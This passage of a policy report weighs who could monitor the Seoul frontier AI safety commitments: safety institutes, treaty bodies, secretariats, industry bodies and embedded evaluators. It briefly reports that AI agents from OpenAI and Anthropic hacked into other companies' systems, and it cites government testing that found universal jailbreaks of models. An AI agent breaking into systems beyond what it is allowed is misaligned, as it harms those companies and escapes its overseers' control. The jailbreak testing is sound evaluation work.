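| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 signatories | None named | None | Companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | None in the text |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | 20 organisations in the first round | OECD collects and publishes reports | Common questions, mostly free-text answers | None | None |
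| EU code (2025) | 9 Seoul signatories and others; xAI for safety only; Meta refused | AI Office | Required contents for frameworks and model reports | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can test models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover under the AI Act |
| State laws (from 2026) | Large developers, with no signature needed | State offices in California and New York | Required contents for frameworks | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Civil penalties in California and New York |
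| White House accord (2026) | 6 signatories, all of them also at Seoul | None | None | An auditor that the company chooses | None in the text; possibly the FTC |

The Hiroshima framework is the fairest comparison with Seoul because it is voluntary, international and not backed by law. Several of the most important Seoul signatories agreed to fill in its common questionnaire within nine months of the summit, so it is hard to believe they would have refused to sign in May 2024 if the commitments had required them to answer one later or had named an office to receive the answers. Meta and xAI might have refused, since neither took part in the first round of Hiroshima reporting.

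Fines and compulsory access to models, however, require legislation, and neither host had a law in May 2024 that would have supported them. The hosts' defenders are right about this part of the claim. The EU spent three years on its AI Act before it had a law to back its code.

Outside audits fall somewhere between the two. Six companies endorsed them in principle in 2026 without a law requiring it, but that was after two of the six, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The text also let each company choose its own auditor. The hosts might have got a similar sentence into the Seoul commitments in 2024, but it might have achieved just as little.

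These examples reveal little about the Chinese signatories. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai were not on the Commission's first list for the EU code, and the White House accord was a US arrangement. The Seoul hosts may have left out a monitor to keep a Chinese company among the signatories, but that is a guess, and nothing since has tested whether they needed to.

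## Could AI safety institutes monitor the commitments?

When the companies signed at Seoul, Britain already had its AI Safety Institute, and the United States was building its own. Either could do part of the monitoring now by sending the twenty signatories a common set of questions and storing the confidential answers. The British institute can also test some models against the limits companies set for themselves. But neither has the mandate or legal power to rule that a company has broken its promise, and the British one depends on access that companies can withdraw.

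### What governments set the institutes up to do

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and the public exchange information. Ministers wrote that it was "not a regulator" and would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Three months later, techUK (2024) reported that the institute called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight".

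In the founding paper, ministers also wrote that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results, a problem that a monitor could help with. They suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" and support a process for companies to disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety. Commitment VII needed something similar six months later.

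The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, had a similar remit. Its strategic vision, published on the day of the Seoul announcement, set goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice and helping institutions coordinate. The institute could not compel companies either, and its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, were voluntary.

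In the Seoul statement of intent, governments said the purpose of their planned network of institutes was to accelerate "the advancement of the science of AI safety". Dennis and colleagues list the network's founding members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Both institutes and the network have since changed their names. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the team worked on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and did not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He claimed that such risks had always been its priorities, which isn't quite right, because the 2023 paper listed bias and effects on democracy among the subjects for early tests. But the Seoul commitments concern severe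 risks, so the narrower remit still covers most of what a monitor would need to test.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The latest change probably follows from an executive order directing agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The network also dropped "safety" from its name, and since December 2025 has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Neither the British nor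 the American institute gained any power to compel companies when it was renamed.

### Four tasks and what each requires

Monitoring the Seoul commitments would involve at least four tasks, and they need very different resources.

| Task | Access | Legal power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the details that companies withhold from the public | Whatever the company sends | None if companies cooperate, but the law must protect trade secrets | A few people with security clearance |
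| Issue a reporting template | None | None | A few specialists in safety frameworks |
| Test whether a model has crossed a company's threshold | The model, ideally before release and with its safeguards off | None if the company agrees; otherwise a right to demand access | Engineers, and experts in weapons and hacking |
| Declare a breach | Internal records, and interviews with employees | Power to demand documents, and a procedure for the company to reply | Investigators and lawyers |

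The British institute could start receiving confidential reports immediately. It already handles unreleased models, and British freedom of information law lets officials withhold trade secrets and information that companies gave in confidence. The obstacle is that Britain is arguably not the home government of any signatory.

The commitments don't define "appointed body", which leaves a way around this. In AGORA's copy, commitment I also mentions test results from "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The US government could appoint the British institute to receive reports from the eleven American signatories. Otherwise the American institute is the obvious recipient, but its budget is only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. Neither institute has announced that it collects such reports.

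An institute needs nobody's permission to write a template questionnaire for the companies. The Seoul text supplies some of the questions, since it says companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The British institute could draft a questionnaire for the twenty companies. It heard companies discuss their frameworks at the November 2024 conference, and it is taking on a larger drafting job. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it will publish details of new international standards before the G20, a group of large economies, meets in Miami.

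The British institute, AISI, has advantages over a private auditor in testing models against the thresholds. It had more than 30 technical researchers by the time of the Seoul summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. Some tests for weapons risks require very sensitive knowledge, which is why ministers argued in 2023 that only governments could run them.

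In October 2026 the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But a company can agree to have its model tested without agreeing to be judged against a safety framework. For that, it would also have to explain what its threshold means in enough detail for someone else to measure it.

Neither the British nor the American institute can declare a company in breach of the commitments in 2026. British ministers wrote at the outset that an evaluation "does not constitute a pass/fail test", and the institute has no right to demand a company's records. The EU's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, is a partial exception because it can enforce the EU's AI Act. But it could not use those powers against a company that broke a Seoul promise without breaking that law.

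### What a published test shows about a promise

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes a result relevant to commitment III, the promise to explain how safeguards will keep risks within a company's thresholds. Testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase.

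This is good evidence from outside the companies that safeguards improved, though skilled testers could still get past them. Whether that breaks a promise depends on what the company promised. Suppose one company's framework requires "robust" safeguards for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, while another's requires safeguards that withstand 20 hours of expert attack. A seven-hour jailbreak would show that the second company had missed its target, but not whether the first had, because the first never defined "robust".

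The result also reveals little about whether a company followed its own procedures. It can't show that the company ran its tests before release, that the right executive approved the launch, or that the model weights were secure. A company could skip all of these steps and still have a model that does well in the institute's tests, or follow them all and release a model with weak safeguards. Checking whether a company followed its procedures requires dates, records and interviews.

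Tests for dangerous capabilities can also miss ones that a more skilled team would find, as ministers acknowledged in 2023. An institute could therefore prove that a model had crossed a threshold more easily than confirm a company's claim that the model had not.

The public would also have to take some findings on trust. According to techUK, the institute publishes only selected results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that companies can't prepare for the tests. A monitor could do the same, but a company accused of a breach would reasonably want to see the evidence.

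### Access that others can withdraw

The main argument against having the institutes police the commitments is that companies would stop cooperating. Some developers were reportedly slow to give the access they had promised at Bletchley, and developers would have even more reason to delay if they expected a test to end in a public accusation.

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico relied on two anonymous sources, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to models in general, but the institute wrote that Anthropic had allowed no organisation outside the United States to use its Mythos 5.1 model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17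 days.

The British institute had not accused any company of breaking a promise when its access was interrupted at the request of a foreign government. Avoiding conflict with companies therefore protects its access less than the argument about goodwill implies. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident about testing the latest models, but said of relying on other people's technology that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

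Companies that end cooperation also lose the institute's help in finding weaknesses to fix before release, which draws on expertise that few private firms have. They therefore have some reason to tolerate a modest reporting duty. Sending companies a questionnaire and publishing a list of who replied would strain the relationship much less than ruling that a company had released a model it promised to hold back.

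### Governments with other aims, and countries outside the network

Governments that run safety institutes also want their own companies to succeed. France has Mistral, and South Korea has Naver and Samsung. The American institute belongs to an administration that has made winning the AI race against China a top priority. An official who found that a leading domestic company had broken its commitments might face pressure to keep quiet, though no government is known to have softened a test result for this reason.

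Britain has fewer AI companies to protect than the United States, so its institute is a more credible judge of American ones. But the British government also has commercial hopes for AI. In July 2026 it moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office. At the same time, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. According to the AI Security Institute page, the institute's official mission is still to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks.

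Another problem is that the network's founding members include the home governments of only fifteen of the twenty signatories. The other five are the three Chinese companies and the two from the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese company would probably be reluctant to send confidential reports to an institute that works closely with Britain's defence laboratory and intelligence community. Those ties grew with the institute's 2025 renaming. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the renaming as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

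Kyle promised in 2025 that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Testing open models helps with Chinese developers, who increasingly publish their model weights, because anyone can test those models without permission. But none of the three Chinese signatories has published a safety framework, so testers have no company threshold to compare their results with. And once the weights are public, nobody can recall them if a test finds a danger.

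### Should the tester also be the judge?

Proposals to strengthen the British institute predate the Seoul summit. In February 2024 Kyle, then in opposition, proposed a statutory code that would require companies to share test data with the government, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The week before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. The Labour government's May 2026 legislative programme still contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted.

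MPs renewed the call on 18 November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British oversight of AI, including no legal power to access models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to halt deployment. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

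A legal right of access would only partly reduce the institute's dependence on goodwill. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but it would have much less leverage over a company that keeps its most capable model in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

People also disagree about who should use any new powers. After the institute was renamed in February 2025, ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed turning it into an independent regulator that would oversee and enforce safety standards. The advantage is that the people who understand the models best could act on their findings without first persuading another agency.

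By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the institute independent of ministers but keeping it out of regulation, because a regulatory role would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The institute would support outside assessments of whether developers' safety practices are adequate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar division of labour for the wider AI testing market, in which the institute would help set requirements and Britain's national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them.

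INPO and the American nuclear regulator divided the work in a similar way, but their arrangement depended on INPO rarely passing on its findings. If the British institute sent every test result to a body that could punish companies, the companies would treat its testers as police, whatever their title. It might work for the institute to keep ordinary results confidential and refer a case only when a company releases a model after the institute has told it that the model crosses one of the company's own thresholds.

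Ministers have not yet chosen either model. Narayan announced new AI protections in October 2026, but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which independent experts could check that developers were managing their risks. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach companies that the institutes' network does not. Downing Street offered companies the institute's help with testing their models but did not say who would decide whether a company had kept its commitments.

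## Could a treaty body, a summit secretariat or an industry body monitor them?

A national safety institute answers to one government, so it is poorly suited to judging companies based elsewhere. Other proposals would assign monitoring to a body serving many countries or the whole industry. A treaty body could impose the heaviest penalties, but it would take years to create and would mainly judge governments. A secretariat for the AI summits could start collecting companies' reports within months but could not check them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own, which would depend on the companies it judged.

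### A treaty body that certifies countries

The most detailed treaty proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), predates the Seoul commitments. It proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. Two of its twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which later signed the commitments.

The idea comes from other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits whether each country can oversee its own airlines. It doesn't license airlines itself, but other countries act on its audit results. The United States, for example, can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of ICAO standards. Ports can similarly detain ships from countries that fall short of shipping standards. The Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' defences against money laundering,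 and uses a list of 11 outcomes to test whether the authorities enforce their laws.

For AI, governments would agree on minimum standards. Each country would then pass them into law and have a regulator enforce them, and the organization's auditors would check both the law and the regulator. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them advanced chips.

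Suppose a company releases a model without running the biological risk test that its country's law requires. The national regulator should notice and punish the company. If it doesn't, the auditors might discover on their next visit that the regulator has never asked any company for its test records. A country that failed to correct this would lose its certificate, and its AI companies would lose foreign customers.

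This procedure could expose a negligent regulator, but it could easily miss a single broken promise. It also depends on national law, so governments would have to turn the Seoul commitments into legal duties before anyone could audit them. One option in the proposal would come closer to monitoring companies, because the organization could inspect them directly on behalf of countries that lack the staff to do so.

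The penalty is severe, which makes it hard to use against a large country. If the United States lost its certificate, other members would have to stop importing many goods made with American AI. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading would risk its own certificate. Countries could then avoid enforcing the ban only by acting together, but they would have a strong reason to do so if most of them depended on American models.

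### The nuclear model and the difficulty of inspecting software

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites. If it finds a violation, it can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. A similar system would work badly for the Seoul commitments because fifteen of the twenty signatories are headquartered in the United States, China or France, each of which can veto Security Council decisions.

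International inspectors might also learn trade secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and propose leaving inspections of AI companies to national regulators partly for this reason.

Software is also harder to track than uranium. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and seal it in containers, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. A company could also divide a training run among data centres in several countries, so no single regulator would see its full size.

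Robert Trager raised this problem on a panel at the Seoul summit, according to Oxford Martin School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). He called for an international system in which AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power would report what they were doing. Comparing the reports could reveal a divided training run. He acknowledged that the computing companies' customers would worry about confidentiality, and suggested reporting only metadata where possible. Governments might also need exceptions for national security.

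Participants at Seoul therefore heard a public case for compulsory-style reporting, although there is no evidence that it entered the negotiations over the companies' commitments. Trager's system would have covered only part of what the companies promised, because records of computing power can show that someone trained a large model, but not whether the company tested it properly or followed its safety framework afterwards.

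### Would enough countries join?

A certifying body needs comparable national laws, which are still rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments other than the two AI superpowers address similar subjects but disagree on nearly everything else, including which models to cover. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover partly by a numerical threshold. An auditor comparing two countries would first have to work out whether their laws covered the same systems.

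In November 2026 Australia announced plans for a regulator that would enforce safety duties on frontier AI companies with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluations. The government has not yet published a draft law.

The American government told the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to accept foreign auditors. It may be more willing to join a body it leads. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Sam Altman proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said other countries' leaders accepted that the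 United States could take the lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Altman's idea, which includes certifying countries, to the IAEA.

It is unclear whether China would be welcome. Dario Amodei told the same meeting that cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips should exclude China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The Chinese government also has its own priorities. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that President Xi Jinping signalled continued support for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

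Aviation is a more hopeful precedent. Chinese law recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so China already relies on an international system of this kind when it benefits Chinese airlines and airports. Chinese AI companies might also accept one if they needed it to sell abroad.

Some supporters would start without either superpower. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-release testing. More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency.

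A smaller coalition has already formed, but without that condition. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings of danger. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. As at Seoul, it isn't clear who would enforce the promises.

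### A secretariat that publishes who has answered

A summit secretariat would need no treaty or new national laws. Velasco and colleagues recommended a small core team in their January 2025 memo. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments. Trager was the memo's senior author, so he evidently saw no conflict between a modest secretariat now and a stronger organization later.

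Other parts of their plan would make it harder for a host to drop the subject, as France did in Paris. A core group of governments would set the agenda on advanced AI, while the host would control a separate programme on public benefits. The memo lists sixteen possible core members, including China and the United Arab Emirates. All twenty Seoul signatories are based in these sixteen members, while only fifteen are based in the founding members of the safety institutes' network.

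A secretariat could monitor the Seoul commitments in much the same way as the UN Global Compact's office monitors its members. Some months before each summit, it would send every signatory the same short questionnaire:

- Where is your current safety framework, and when did you last change it?
- Which tests did you run on your newest model, and did you finish them before the public could use it?
- Which outsiders tested the model, and how long did they have?
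- Has any model reached one of your thresholds, and what did you do?

The secretariat would publish the answers and the names of companies that didn't reply. By METR's count, eight signatories have no published framework, so each would have to say so in answer to the first question or be listed as not replying. The secretariat could also check some answers. If a company claimed to have finished its tests before release, the secretariat could compare that claim with the public launch date and ask the outside testers when they received the model.

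It could not demand internal records or punish a false answer. Like the Global Compact, it would rely mainly on publicity, which would do much more to get companies to answer than to keep their answers honest.

The hardest decision is where to put a monitoring body. The OECD already has staff and a working questionnaire for the Hiroshima code, so it could probably begin soonest. But China is not a member, and Chinese companies might ignore its letters. The United Nations includes China and had set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by July 2026, according to a later briefing by Velasco and colleagues. But a body open to every country would struggle to agree on what to ask, and the American government has reportedly objected even to mentioning the UN in a summit statement.

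These drawbacks are less serious for a secretariat than for a treaty body, because companies would supply the answers. An American company is free to answer a UN questionnaire even if the US government dislikes it. If neither organisation is acceptable, past and future hosts could lend a few officials, much as Britain did for the scientific report on AI safety. The team would be cheap and quick to assemble, but its independence would depend on the governments paying its staff. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that a permanent secretariat is more credible and effective when it is independent of the organisation's members.

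### Demis Hassabis and the financial model

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would measure dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

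His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members, that writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities and watches markets for manipulation.

FINRA is private, but its power comes from federal law. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

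An AI body without a similar law could examine a model and express concern, but the company could resign from the body and keep selling the model. Hassabis seems to have anticipated this, since his voluntary reviews could later become a condition of market access. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis's essay that White House officials were reviewing a plan along these lines, developed with the treasury secretary's involvement.

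### The companies go ahead without the government

In September CNN reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks.

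Most of the details about the planned authority come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026) relays in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. No launch had been confirmed by the end of November 2026.

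*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese financial journalist 李, gives a fuller account of the same report. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's plan, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The proposed authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments.

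That last task could include the Seoul commitments, and no other plan from the companies comes as close to covering them. But the three founders are the companies that had safety frameworks before Seoul. Signatories without a framework would be covered only if they chose to join, and the authority is not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round. It would also be easier for the authority to specify how to keep a commitment than to announce that a founding member had broken one.

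The companies have not decided whether the authority would test models itself or what it could do to a member that failed. They are reportedly considering Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, although they had not yet approached everyone on their list. She would bring expertise in testing, but her involvement might make METR, one of the few organisations that count safety frameworks, less independent of the companies it studies.

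### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei made a more intrusive proposal, that companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that the evaluators could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", as Rubio-Licht quotes him. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this without waiting for others and that Altman had pledged to match it.

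An evaluator with that access could read test records, find out who approved a release and check whether the company's security matched its framework, which outsiders can't do. For two of the twenty signatories, this would verify promises that the Seoul text left to the companies.

The public value of outside evaluation depends on what evaluators are allowed to do with their findings. A company that can end their contract or stop them from publishing could keep a breach private, much as it could with the auditor in the White House accord. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were agreed measurements, ways to report failures to people outside the company, and a duty to fix those failures.

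Congress could supply some of those tools. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that draft, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model.

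The bill would reserve that last step for dangers that are foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Skipping a promised test would not by itself meet that threshold. Still, a duty to report to the government would give evaluators' findings a recipient outside the company, which neither voluntary pledge guarantees. Neither bill is law yet.

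### Capture and competition law

A body that companies fund may start to protect them, a problem known as regulatory capture. The largest AI developers could also write standards that suit their own methods and disadvantage smaller rivals. Some people quoted by The Information fear that the new authority could shut developers of open models out of standard-setting. Smaller labs have already objected to not being told the government's own rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

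A different board could reduce the problem. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, divides its members into environmental, social and economic groups with equal votes, so timber companies can't control it alone. An AI body could give independent researchers and public-interest groups enough votes to block a weak standard. Exempting small developers would also help. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

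Competition law is a separate difficulty, because a court may see a cartel when rivals agree to delay their products, even for safety reasons. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had accused the labs of trying to shut out competitors, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

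His concern applies much more to a coordinated slowdown than to monitoring. An independent office can check whether each company published a framework and ran the tests it promised, and rivals would not have to agree on prices or release dates. The office could also keep each company's secrets from the others. If a government agency approved the rules, as the SEC does for FINRA, that would be a further safeguard. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* also argues for making the companies' offer enforceable.

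### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Chinese signatories | Independence | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body certifying countries | Years, because national laws have to come first | Covered if China joins, or if its companies need access to members' markets | Separate from companies, but exposed to pressure from powerful members | Loss of trade, imposed through members' laws |
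| Summit secretariat | Months, if hosts or an existing organisation lend staff | Can write to all three, but cannot make them reply | Depends on who employs and pays the team | Publishing names |
| Industry standards body | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | None is known to be involved | Weak unless outsiders control the board | Little without a law; potentially exclusion from the market with one |
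| Embedded evaluators | Could begin company by company | None has made the pledge | Depends on their contracts and freedom to report | None under the pledges; a court order in extreme cases under Anthropic's bill |

The treaty proposal has progressed the slowest. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. Four summits have taken place since they wrote, but governments have not created the organization.

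The industry plan is weakest on Chinese participation. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, has become a place to share information about Chinese competitors copying American models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A Chinese company is unlikely to want the same firms to inspect its unreleased models. Elon Musk has suggested that American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models before release. That would expose both sides to the same scrutiny, but he has not said how the companies would protect their secrets or who would settle a dispute over the results.
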